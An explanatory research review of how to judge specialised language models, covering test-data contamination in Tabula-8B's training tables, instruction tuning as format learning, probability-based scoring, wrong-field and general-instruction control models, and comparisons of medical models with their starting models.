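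The averages suggest that the insurance table may well be in the financial group. Eight of that group's 12 datasets are clearly stock or cryptocurrency prices, and Tabula-8B's lift on them was between 70 and 74 points. The whole group averages 66.1, so the other four must average about 54. The insurance table, with a lift of 40.5, would fit among them, but other tables might fit as well. Whichever group it belongs to, removing it lowers the headline figure, the share of the gap that Alpaca+Q closed, from 71% to about 67%.

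### Three kinds of contamination

Gorla and Puduppully found three kinds of leak in T4, Tabula-8B's training collection. The most direct is a complete copy of a test dataset, in which the task is to predict whether a woman takes part in the labour force from her age, education, children and family finances. All 753 rows are in T4, with the answers. Some column names differ, such as "k618" for "kids618", and the answers are "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0, but the values match. Puduppully presents Tabula-8B's 99.6% accuracy on this dataset as memorisation.

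The prompt also gives each woman's working hours and wage, which is another possible explanation for the result. In the two rows that the paper prints, a woman with 1,640 hours and a wage of 3.658 is in the labour force, while a woman with zero for both is not. A model could work out this rule from the solved examples and score very highly without memorising anything. The copy in T4 makes the result unfit as evidence of generalisation, but doesn't prove that Tabula-8B used the copy.

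Another kind of leak involves individual records that appear in several tables, each time with the value to be predicted. T4 contains the Bitcoin prices for 27 May 2019 in three places and those for 20 April 2021 in four, always with the exact closing price. Gorla and Puduppully found similar matches for Netflix, Tesla and two other price series. They print one or two matching records for each series and don't report what proportion of the test rows T4 contains.

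Memorising these prices would help a model little. Each answer is a range, and the limits of the ranges come from the test dataset. A model that had memorised a close of 8,805.78 would still have to find the range that contains it, just as it would with the adjusted close in the prompt. Tabula-8B's lead over Alpaca+Q on share prices could come from more practice at finding the right range, since Tabula-8B had trained on over 2,000 times as many table rows.

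In the subtlest kind, which the paper calls task leakage, T4 contains facts that answer the question but not the test rows themselves. One dataset lists workouts on Peloton exercise equipment with their dates, and the task is to predict the day of the week. A search for the workouts by identification number, time and instructor found none. But a search for one of the dates, 30 November 2021, together with "Tuesday" found 844 records in unrelated tables. Most came from power grid monitoring, 91 from bus schedules and one from a table of prayer times.

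Calling this contamination is more debatable. If the Peloton task is meant to test whether a model can calculate a weekday, remembered dates spoil it. But someone who just wants missing weekdays filled in wouldn't mind if the model had learned the calendar from bus schedules, and Gardner and colleagues hoped, among other things, that their training would teach the model general facts from many tables. The stronger objection is that the task needs only one column, so success on it is poor evidence that a model can combine information from a whole row.

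### From a leak to its effect

Gorla and Puduppully can't rule out undetected leaks because they could search only part of T4. They looked for distinctive names, column titles and combinations of values, so they could have missed a copy with different names or rounded values. The 14 non-financial tables in the test of Alpaca+Q may therefore contain leaks too.

Looking mainly at the best results also makes it harder to measure the effect of leaks. If T4 contained as many copies of the datasets on which Tabula-8B failed as of those on which it succeeded, leaks would be a poor explanation for its successes.

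Gardner and colleagues checked all their test datasets for leaks, flagging a dataset as possibly leaked if all its column names also appeared in a T4 table. This was true of 50 of the 169 UniPredict datasets. Tabula-8B was less accurate on the flagged datasets than on the others, and its lead over XGBoost was smaller there. They found no clear relationship between the number of apparent copies and accuracy.

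But their check was crude. Generic column names such as "Date", "Open" and "Close" cause false alarms, and the check would have missed the copy of the labour-force data because its columns have different names. Many such errors in sorting the datasets could hide a real effect of contamination.

A table's presence in T4 also doesn't mean that Tabula-8B trained on it. Training covered only a small part of T4 and used each table at most once. If tables were drawn at random, the model had about an 8% chance of training on any particular one, and about a 28% chance of training at least once on a Bitcoin record that appears in four separate tables. A weekday that appears in hundreds of records is much more likely to have been included. For each table it did train on, the model was trained to predict only one column, so the labour-force answers might have been part of the input instead.

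Alpaca+Q offers another check because it never trained on T4. In one of the suspect datasets, the task is to name a Pokémon's type, such as water or dragon. The Alpaca control got 88.2% right and Tabula-8B 99.0%. Gorla and Puduppully looked up the 98 Pokémon that the Alpaca control got wrong, found all of them in T4 with the correct types, and suggested that memorisation explains Tabula-8B's advantage. But Alpaca+Q scored 96.8%, although none of its 20 table sources is about Pokémon. On the Peloton task, it scored 94.2%, compared with Tabula-8B's 99.4%. Leaks from T4 may explain Tabula-8B's remaining lead of a few points on these two datasets, but a model can evidently score highly on both without them.

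Research on other models also suggests that one exposure may not be enough for memorisation. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, found signs of memorisation in table-prediction models under specific conditions, including fine-tuning on a single task with many passes over the same rows. Those models differ in kind from Tabula-8B, so their evidence is only suggestive here. However, Gorla and Puduppully cite Bordt and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised popular tables and lost 6 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers altered the data.

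The most direct way to measure the effect would be to repeat Tabula-8B's whole training run without the suspect tables. For the Bitcoin task, a test that needs no retraining would keep each date but replace the prices with those of another day. A model that uses the adjusted close would choose the range for the new price, while one that recalls the close from the date would choose the range for the original price.

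## What tuning on unrelated instructions teaches a model

Training on Alpaca raised Llama 3-8B's accuracy on one weather table from 0.1% to 60.4%, according to the scores that Gorla and Puduppully list for each dataset. Alpaca contains material like health tips and explanations of fractions, which doesn't teach a model to read such a table. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 43.8%, and Tabula-8B scored 77.4%. The Alpaca-trained control therefore had some skill at this task, while the base model seemed to have none.

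### Scores far below guessing

As on the mushrooms table, the base model's score is too low for ignorance to explain. A model that gave valid answers could score 0.1% only by avoiding the right one almost every time. Far more likely, almost none of the base model's outputs contained a usable answer. The researchers extracted each model's choice from the text it generated, and a base model might describe the weather in words other than the given choices, or continue the prompt with another row.

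*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar gap between scoring zero and guessing. The experiment continued training a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, many times with different random seeds, on data that was 10% MMLU questions. Some runs ended near 0% on MMLU and others at 25% or more, 25% being the score for guessing among four options. The paper attributes the scores near zero to format failure. All the runs used the same data, so whether a model this small learned to give valid answers depended partly on the random seed. Larger models learned to do so reliably.

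A model can learn to give valid answers without becoming good at the task. On a table of growing conditions, where the task is to recommend a crop, the base model scored 0.0% and the Alpaca control 5.7%, barely above the majority-class baseline of 5.2%. On a table of songs labelled with weather, the control rose from 0.0% to 14.5%, about half the baseline of 28.0%. Tuning on general instructions probably made the answers valid on both of these tables and on the weather table, but the valid answers were much good only on the weather table.

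When there are only two possible answers, a model can also score low by nearly always giving the less common one. The base model scored 27.8% at predicting which customers would leave a telecoms company, close to the 26.9% for always giving the less common answer. The control scored 72.2%, close to the 73.1% for always giving the more common answer. Instruction tuning may have done little here except switch the model from one default answer to the other.

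The base model also did well on some tables, with 67.7% on Pokémon types and 70.6% on Udemy courses, so it could sometimes answer in the expected form. Gorla and Puduppully don't report how often each model's outputs were valid, or which of their two prompt formats they gave the base model. If the base model received Tabula-8B's special markers, which it had never trained on, some of its failures may have come from the prompt.

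### Scoring only the permitted answers

A tester can remove invalid answers from the score by not letting the model write freely. Instead, the tester reads off the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer and counts the most probable one as its choice:

choice = the permitted answer y with the highest p(y | prompt)

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests what models know about the US population by comparing the probabilities they give to each answer option. One question is whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, with the options "A. yes" and "B. no". In the paper's illustration, a model gives A a probability of 0.01 and B 0.03, and the other 0.96 goes to text that isn't an answer. The paper rescales the first two to 25% and 75%. A model like this leans towards "no", but would probably fail if it had to write its answer.

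The method, which some tests of medical models also use, has its own biases. A model may favour an option because of its position in the list, so Plečko and colleagues average over different orders of the options. If the tester scores whole answers instead of letters, long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones.

Gorla and Puduppully report no such test, but running one would need no new training. If the base Llama 3-8B scored about 60% on the weather table this way, the Alpaca training had probably changed only how the model answered. If it scored about 44% or less, the training must have done something more, such as helping the model use the four solved rows in the prompt.

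A model may also be able to use a fact in one format but not another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able, during pretraining, to answer different kinds of question about the same facts. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps, answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and judge whether a statement was true only in the last stage of pretraining. A test in one format may therefore miss knowledge that a test in another would reveal.

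### Learning what an answer looks like

Research on the small models of 2023 had already suggested that much of the early gain from instruction tuning comes from learning the form of an answer. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter model on several hundred language tasks and tested it on others. Each task came with a definition and solved examples. In one version, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of all other tasks. The resulting models did almost as well as those trained on full definitions.

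In another version, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but used examples with wrong answers in the right form. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, but with 200, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Before tuning, only 27% of the model's outputs on classification tasks were permitted labels, and 12.8% were correct. Training on a single item from each task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Picking a permitted label at random would have scored 42.6%, so learning which answers were allowed could account for the whole gain. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, which random guessing can't explain.

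Kung and Peng also showed how much invalid answers can distort a comparison. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34.0% on the classification tasks, worse than guessing, and only 65% of its outputs were valid. Their own model, trained on ten items per task, scored 44.3%. When they restricted both models to the permitted labels, T0 scored higher, at 51.3% against 47.1%.

One of their comparisons comes close to a general-instruction control:

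| Model | Accuracy on classification tasks |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untouched | 4.4% |
| Random choice of a permitted label | 42.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B tuned on general instructions | 45.1% |
| LLaMA-7B tuned on the collection's own training tasks | 59.2% |

Tuning on general instructions produced 74% of the gain over the base model that came from tuning on the collection's own tasks. But Alpaca-7B, the model tuned on general instructions, beat random guessing by only 2.4 points, compared with 16.5 for the model tuned on the collection's tasks. The Alpaca control's results on tables show the same pattern, with a large share of the gain over the base model but a small share of the margin over guessing. The pattern therefore isn't limited to tables, and can arise wherever a base model starts far below guessing.

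Besides labels, instruction tuning taught Alpaca-7B to use the meaning of a definition, mainly on tasks where it couldn't simply choose a label. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions from its test prompts, its score on tasks that required free text, which measures overlap with a reference answer, fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Its classification accuracy fell by only 3.4 points.

Tuned models also used the examples in the prompt. When Kung and Peng put wrong answers in the test examples, scores fell for every model they had tuned, mostly on analogy tasks, where the examples show which relation to apply. A model that uses examples this way has an advantage on table rows that follow four solved ones. The experiment doesn't show that tuning caused this behaviour, though. In Gardner and colleagues' tests, a single solved row sharply raised the accuracy of the base Llama 3-8B.

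### Following instructions after narrow training

Hewitt and colleagues tested how much of this ability a base model already has. They tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good answers without the requests, so the training could not teach the model which answer belongs to which request. Another language model then compared its replies with those of a copy tuned on both requests and answers. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. Against that copy, the model tuned only on answers won 43.3% of the time, and the untuned base model won 2.4%.

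They also measured how often the base model gave the answer to a request a higher probability than the answer to a different request. It did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The base model could already match answers to requests, but it evidently gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either answer.

To find out how small a change would be enough, Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and trained nothing. At each step, the rules adjusted the base model's probability for every possible next token w:

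p(w) ∝ p_base(w) × p_rules(w)

One rule made a reply more likely to end the longer it grew. Another discouraged tokens that the reply already contained, and the third raised or lowered the probability of 15 particular tokens, such as "I" and "should". The base model won 24.4% of comparisons with all three rules. Removing the rule about ending reduced this to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the other rules caused. Stopping at the right point also matters in a benchmark, because a base model that writes the right label and then keeps writing may lose the mark, depending on how the tester extracts the answer.

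The result with the most direct bearing on specialised models came from training on one narrow kind of material at a time:

| Training data for Llama-2-7B | Examples | Wins against the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% |

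A model trained only on poems could write a passable answer to a question about the names of US states. The exception was the model trained on chess, which replied to almost everything with chess games. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this is partly because chess openings are predictable. They repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining. Again, every kind of material except chess produced a substantial improvement.

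These win rates measure the quality of open-ended replies, not accuracy on a benchmark. Narrow training can also leave a model with habits that would lower its benchmark score. The model trained on mathematics often ended unrelated replies with four hash signs and a number, which is how answers were marked in its training problems.

### Why the two effects do not simply add

Domain training is usually narrow, so it may unintentionally teach a model to follow instructions. Tabula-8B could have learned this from any of its training examples, because each one paired a request with a valid answer.

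This makes it hard to divide a specialised model's gain between instruction following and domain knowledge. Gorla and Puduppully credit 69% of Tabula-8B's improvement to instruction tuning and 31% to training on tables, which assumes that the two effects add up. A simple model shows why they may not. Suppose that a model gives a valid answer with probability v, and that its valid answers are correct with probability a. Then:

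accuracy = v × a

Suppose, using invented figures, that the base model gives a valid answer half the time, either kind of training makes every answer valid, and domain knowledge raises *a* from 60% to 70%.

| | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Half the answers valid | 30% | 35% |
| All answers valid | 60% | 70% |

The same knowledge adds 5 points to the score of a model that often fails to answer and 10 points to the score of one that always answers. From a starting score of 30%, the control would rise to 60% and the specialised model to 70%, so the control's gain would be 75% of the specialised model's. But the specialised model learned to give valid answers from its own domain data, without general instructions.

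### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving all the models in a comparison enough of the same practice at the type of task before testing them, which avoids having to divide up the gain. They tried this on the 56 base models whose MMLU scores had depended so much on experience with multiple choice. For MMLU, the practice was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it was about 600,000 problems from two other collections.

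To measure the lead of newer models, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the score for guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. Before the practice, θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards it was small and not statistically significant on either, because the older models had improved far more than the newer ones.

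The researchers checked the method on a lead they had created themselves. They trained some of the older models on the task, and those models then outscored the rest by about as much as the newer models had. Training both groups further on the task removed this lead too.

Equal practice also changed the GSM8K ranking. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. Before practice, the Qwen 1.5 models looked better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models on both tests, but afterwards all three families scored about as well as expected from the computation used to pretrain them. MMLU scores at first seemed to rise above guessing only in models pretrained with about 10²² operations, but after practice on 64,000 examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰.

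On MMLU, the newer models' lead also disappeared without any practice when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to the full answers, instead of asking for a letter. It is therefore less likely that the practice questions had simply taught the older models facts they lacked. GSM8K had no such check, and 600,000 practice problems may well have taught the models some mathematics.

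To apply the method to a specialised model, researchers would give that model and its starting model the same practice with the test's format, much as Wang and Heckel did with mathematics models. It is hard to find enough practice material that does not also teach the subject, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concede that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable for many tasks.

The term "base model" also needs care. Pretraining for Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data, and Meta chose Llama 3's pretraining mixture partly by its effect on benchmark scores. A general-instruction control may add little to such a model, which has already had much of the same training.

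### Tests on which tuning lowers the score

Instruction tuning doesn't always help. The Alpaca control did no better than its base model on about a fifth of the 119 classification tables. On records of fetal health, for instance, the base model scored 73.3% and the control 66.2%.

Plečko and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, including Llama 3-8B, on 94 questions about population statistics. Tuning made little difference overall, improving some models and harming others. They scored only the permitted answers, so the base models were not penalised for invalid ones, which may be why tuning lacked its usual advantage. All the models also did badly, so there was little skill for tuning to bring out.

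*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences. Each model had 20 attempts at a question, which counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Without solved examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3-70B solved 90.8% of GSM8K problems, 32.7 percentage points more than the instruction-tuned version. For Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, the base version led by 31.2 points. With eight solved examples, the gap for Llama 3-70B shrank to about 4 points.

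They also tested the models on MedCalc, a set of over 1,000 clinical calculations, without solved examples:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.7% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3-70B | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.2% | 70.1% |

The table leaves out two other pairs. Their base models are different but have identical published scores in six of seven categories, probably because of an error.

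The base model won four of these six comparisons, but the method favoured it. Munjal and colleagues made each base model start its attempts with different words, but drew the tuned models' attempts at random. More varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. The results are good evidence that base models can do these calculations, but only weak evidence that a user who asks once would get a better answer from them. The grading program also affected the results on another mathematics test, where the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one program and by 0.8 under another.

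### When a control fails to recover a score

If general tuning can lower a score, a control that scores far below the specialised model doesn't prove the domain material was necessary. The tuning may have weakened a skill the starting model had, or failed to teach the format of the test. The number of solved examples also matters. Judging by the GSM8K results, a control that does badly without examples might do well with eight.

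A failed control can make specialised training look more necessary than it is, as the Peloton table shows. The Alpaca control named the right weekday for 21.2% of the workouts, no better than always giving the most common day, while Tabula-8B, trained on four million tables, scored 99.4%. But Alpaca+Q, which added 10,000 table rows to the control's training, came within about five points of Tabula-8B. Those rows had number ranges as their answers, not weekdays, so they probably helped the model use what it already knew about dates.

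Most of the 78-point gap therefore came from a problem that a small amount of unrelated table data could fix. A control model's poor score is stronger evidence for domain training if nearly all of the model's answers are valid and restricting it to the permitted answers doesn't close the gap.

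## Two studies in which the control upheld domain training

Domain training can also clearly beat its control. In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa further on text from the same field as each test. To check whether any extra text would help as much, they also trained it on text from an unrelated field, which mostly left its scores unchanged or lowered them. A January 2026 study of preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, made a similar comparison using summaries and also found that domain material mattered.

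### Extra training on the wrong field

RoBERTa learned from 160 GB of English text by predicting hidden words. To use it for classification, developers add a small layer and train the whole model on labelled examples. The added layer lets the model choose from a fixed list of labels instead of writing an answer.

Gururangan and colleagues trained four copies of RoBERTa on more raw text, one each on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles and Amazon reviews. Each copy received 12,500 updates. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy, and the original RoBERTa, on labelled examples of the tasks they would test it on, with two tasks from each field.

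For the control, they tested the news copy on the computer science tasks and the computer science copy on the news tasks, and swapped the biomedical and reviews copies in the same way. They chose these pairings because the fields shared little vocabulary. Each control was also the specialised model for two other tasks, so a failed training run is an unlikely explanation for its low scores.

| Task | Original RoBERTa | Right field | Wrong field |
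|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt: how a chemical and a protein are related | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| RCT: the role of each sentence in a trial abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| ACL-ARC: why one paper cites another | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| SciERC: how two scientific terms are related | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| HyperPartisan: whether a news article is strongly partisan | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| AGNews: the topic of a news article | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
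| Helpfulness: whether a review is helpful | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| IMDB: whether a film review is positive | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| Average | 81.3 | 84.0 | 80.1 |

The scores are F1 averages over five runs. Training on the right field raised the average by almost 3 points, and training on the wrong field, the control, lowered it by about 1, so the control's share of the gain is negative. The accuracy ratio would not have shown this, because the control's average is still 95% of the specialised model's, higher than the 92.2% reported for the Tabula-8B control.

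The control's drop comes mainly from HyperPartisan, the least reliable task. Its test set has only 65 articles, and the researchers replaced runs in which training failed. On a separate development set, also of 65 articles, the copy trained on news scored 79.1, below the original's 84.0. Without this task, the control's average is about level with the original's, and the specialised model leads both by almost 3 points.

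The gains were also uneven across fields. RoBERTa's original training data already included a lot of news. Further training on news made it slightly worse at predicting hidden words in news articles and made no difference on AGNews. The largest gains came on scientific papers, whose vocabulary differed most from that of the original data.

### The two exceptions

Training on text from the wrong field raised the score on two tasks, both from computer science. The model trained further on news beat the original model by 3.4 points on ACL-ARC and 1.9 on SciERC. These gains were 27% and 54% of those from training on computer science papers. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that further training on any text may sometimes help.

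The evidence for this is weak. ACL-ARC has only 139 test items, and the original model's scores on it had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across the five runs. On the development sets, the news copy scored 3.2 points below the original on ACL-ARC and 0.1 above it on SciERC. The development scores also weaken the evidence for the largest gain in the table, since training on computer science papers improved ACL-ARC by 12.4 points on the test set but only 1.9 on the development set. On SciERC, the same training added 3.5 points on the test set and 4.6 on the development set.

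### When training damages the control

On average, the specialised model leads the control by 3.9 points but leads the original model by only 2.75. Over a quarter of its lead over the control therefore comes from the control's decline from the original.

Some of this damage shows in RoBERTa's loss when predicting hidden words in biomedical papers, which rose from 1.32 to 2.23 after training on reviews (lower is better). Reviews are also much shorter than papers, so the control's training documents differed from the biomedical copy's in length as well as subject.

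Training on a different wrong field might have done less harm. Gururangan and colleagues also tested the news copy on the two reviews tasks, where it scored 65.5 and 95.0, no worse than the original, while the biomedical copy scored 65.1 and 94.1. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) also found mixed effects when the training text and the task came from different fields, with larger gains when the two were more similar.

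Training a model on text from the same field as a task can still lower its score on that task. The original RoBERTa scored 81.9 on ChemProt, a biomedical task. It scored 82.6 after the researchers trained it on ChemProt's own unlabelled text, but 80.4 after they trained it on the text of RCT, the other biomedical task. The benefit may therefore depend on something narrower than biomedicine.

The damage can be much larger than anything in the RoBERTa experiment. In *Everything in Moderation* (2026), further training on educational web text lowered a model's score on one reasoning test from 83.6% to 29.2%. A specialised model could beat such a control by 50 points and still score lower than the model it started from. Gururangan and colleagues' conclusion is safer because they also tested the original RoBERTa, which the specialised copies beat on seven tasks and matched on the eighth.

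### What all the copies had in common

The wrong-field control recovered so little partly because the original RoBERTa lacked little except training on the right text. It too had trained on labelled examples of each task, from 515 articles for HyperPartisan to about 115,000 reviews for Helpfulness, and the added layer made invalid answers impossible. The untouched Llama 3-8B had neither advantage in the tests on tables, so its control could gain a lot just by learning to answer properly.

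Training on general instructions differs from training on the wrong field, and Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) tested both in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on web text and, partway through, began mixing in code, mathematics problems or FLAN, a collection of instructions for language tasks. They then fine-tuned every model on the target data.

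For the largest model, adding code to the web text lowered the loss on Python code from 2.174 to 1.888, while adding general instructions left it at 2.174. On school mathematics, adding mathematics lowered the loss from 0.942 to 0.851, while adding instructions left it at 0.942. General instructions therefore made no measurable difference once every model had been through the same fine-tuning.

This comparison has its own weakness, because the models trained on about ten times as much added code as added instructions. The instructions made almost no difference even when the target was LIMA, a set of general requests and answers, so there may have been too few of them to help with anything. Liu and colleagues also measured only loss, and lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy.

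Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) provide more direct evidence that shared fine-tuning matters. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, they trained LLaMA-7B on raw text from three fields, a method developers have also used for medical models. They then compared each specialised model with the original, first by prompting both and then by fine-tuning both on the test tasks.

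| Field | Prompted: original | Prompted: specialised | Fine-tuned: original | Fine-tuned: specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 44.2 | 41.7 | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| Finance | 58.6 | 57.6 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Law | 34.2 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 45.4 |

After fine-tuning, the specialised model was ahead in all three fields, although prompting alone would have suggested that domain training had failed in biomedicine and finance. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on raw text taught the model about each field but damaged its ability to answer prompts. Their separate tests of factual knowledge support this only weakly, with gains of 0.4 points in biomedicine and 0.6 in law.

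Training on text from an unrelated field can help a lot when the starting model lacks a skill that any text could teach. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) describes a model that had learned to represent words or parts of words but needed to represent whole passages. Training it on Reddit posts improved its handling of abstracts from a machine learning conference. The paper attributes most of that improvement to learning to represent sentences, since the posts had little in common with the abstracts. Scientific abstracts from other fields helped more than Reddit posts did, so the domain still mattered.

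Models can also get the same practice at a task without seeing labelled examples from the field they are tested on. In *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?*, Uppaal, Li and Hu (2024) trained copies of the model T5 on the raw text of either clothing or film reviews. They then taught every copy to label reviews as positive or negative, using only clothing reviews. On film reviews, the copy trained on film text scored 82.3%, and the copy trained on clothing text scored 76.5%. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that predicting a hidden word like "loved" teaches a model about sentiment. If so, the raw text may have helped by giving the model practice at the task in the vocabulary of film reviews, rather than by teaching it facts about films.

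### One teacher, two domains

The preference-tuning study had a different confound. Its researchers had tuned Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts and wanted it to summarise news articles. They used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to write summaries of news articles for it to learn from. This worked well, but the smaller model might have improved just because the larger one wrote better summaries than people had, whatever the subject.

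To separate the two explanations, the researchers had the same teacher summarise the Reddit posts as well. In each case, they first trained the smaller model to reproduce the teacher's summaries. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. The teacher's summary was always preferred to the original.

They measured success by win rate, the percentage of test items for which another language model, GPT-5-nano, preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary. They randomised the order of the two summaries.

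| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate on news | Win rate on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 15.96% | 44.97% |
| Reddit posts with the original responses | 58.09% | 89.87% |
| Reddit posts with the teacher's summaries | 62.88% | 90.52% |
| News articles with the teacher's summaries | 78.50% | 95.79% |

Using the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts raised the win rate on news by 4.8 points, and switching from Reddit posts to news raised it by another 15.6. The researchers conclude that domain relevance accounts for most of the benefit. Without the DPO stage, the difference was even larger (83.37% against 44.15%).

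The amount of data doesn't explain this result. News articles outnumbered Reddit examples by about three to one, but when the researchers used only a tenth of the teacher's news summaries, the win rate on news fell by 1.4 points.

On Reddit posts, the model trained on news also led the model trained on Reddit, by 5.3 points with DPO and by 23.3 without it. This result is harder to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion, because the model trained on Reddit should have won more often there if news data had helped only by being about news. The news articles were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts, so the teacher may have written fuller summaries of them, and the judge may rate fuller summaries higher whatever their subject.

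Subtracting this general advantage leaves 10.3 points (15.6 − 5.3) that are specific to news, about half of the total 20.4-point improvement over training on the original Reddit data. The 10.3 figure may be too high. A model that already wins 90% of comparisons on Reddit has little room to improve, so 5.3 points may understate how much the news data helped in general.

A model can also raise its win rate by resembling its teacher. In a sample of 200 news articles, the judge preferred the teacher's summary to the reference 96.5% of the time. Models trained on the teacher's news summaries copied a template that began "The article discusses". About 10% of their summaries followed it, compared with 0.2% of the human ones. Some of their advantage on news may therefore come from learning how the teacher summarises articles, which is closer to format than to knowledge of the news.

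The researchers compared the judge with human readers on requests for advice but not on summaries. Individual readers agreed with the judge on 62% to 80% of the pairs where they had a preference, about as often as they agreed with one another. The experiment that used the same teacher in both domains also covered only one model and one direction, from Reddit to news.

How much of the gain the control recovered depends heavily on the starting point. The model trained on the teacher's Reddit summaries achieved 75% of the gain on news when measured from the untouched Llama-3.1-8B, more than the 69% for the Alpaca control on tables. It achieved only 23% when measured from the model trained on the original Reddit data. The higher figure includes the gain from learning to summarise at all, which Reddit posts can teach as well as news articles can.

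## Medical language models against the models they came from

Many downloadable medical language models began as general models such as Llama or Mistral, so testers can compare each one with the model it came from. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, did this for seven medical language models and two that also take images. They found little sign that further training on medical text raised scores, although it had become the usual way to build such models and developers generally reported gains. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical language models beat their starting models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. The two image models won one comparison of 16 and lost two.

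### A separate prompt for every model

The language models answered closed-ended questions from 13 datasets, including two versions of MedQA and nine medical and biological subjects from MMLU. Jeong and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured medical models, because testers often gave every model the same prompt. A small difference in a prompt's layout can change a model's score, and the best layout for one model is rarely the best for another.

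They therefore searched for each model's best prompt separately. For most models, they combined 11 layouts with 10 sets of solved examples and tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 practice questions from each dataset. If a medical model's developers had recommended a layout for such questions, they kept that layout and searched only for the best set of examples. They then ran each model on the real test with its best combination.

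They also checked whether each difference could be due to chance. From a test set of n questions, they drew n at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the medical model's accuracy minus the other model's. They did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The medical model won if the whole range lay above zero, lost if it lay below, and tied otherwise.

A tie under this rule doesn't mean that two models are equally good. If exactly one of them is right on a share d of the questions, the lead needed for a win is roughly

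1.96 × √(d / n)

If d is 20%, that is about 9 points on the 100 genetics questions from MMLU and 1.4 points on the 4,183 medical exam questions from MedMCQA. The ties could therefore include many small gains, as well as small losses.

### One prompt for both models

Jeong and colleagues then gave both models in each pair the prompt chosen for the medical one, keeping the significance test. Converted from percentages to numbers of datasets, the results with three solved examples were:

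| Medical model | Starting model | Separate prompts: won / tied / lost | Medical model's prompt for both: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 / 9 / 0 | 5 / 8 / 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0 / 9 / 4 | 0 / 13 / 0 |
| Clinical Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0 / 7 / 4 | 6 / 5 / 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | 1 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 9 / 0 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0 / 3 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 5 |
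| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6 / 7 / 0 | 0 / 13 / 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 / 1 / 12 | 1 / 6 / 6 |
| Total | | 11 / 44 / 34 | 21 / 57 / 11 |

With separate prompts, the medical models lost three times as often as they won. With a shared prompt, they won almost twice as often as they lost. The verdict on Clinical Camel reversed completely. (It has only 11 datasets because its developers had trained it on part of MedQA.)

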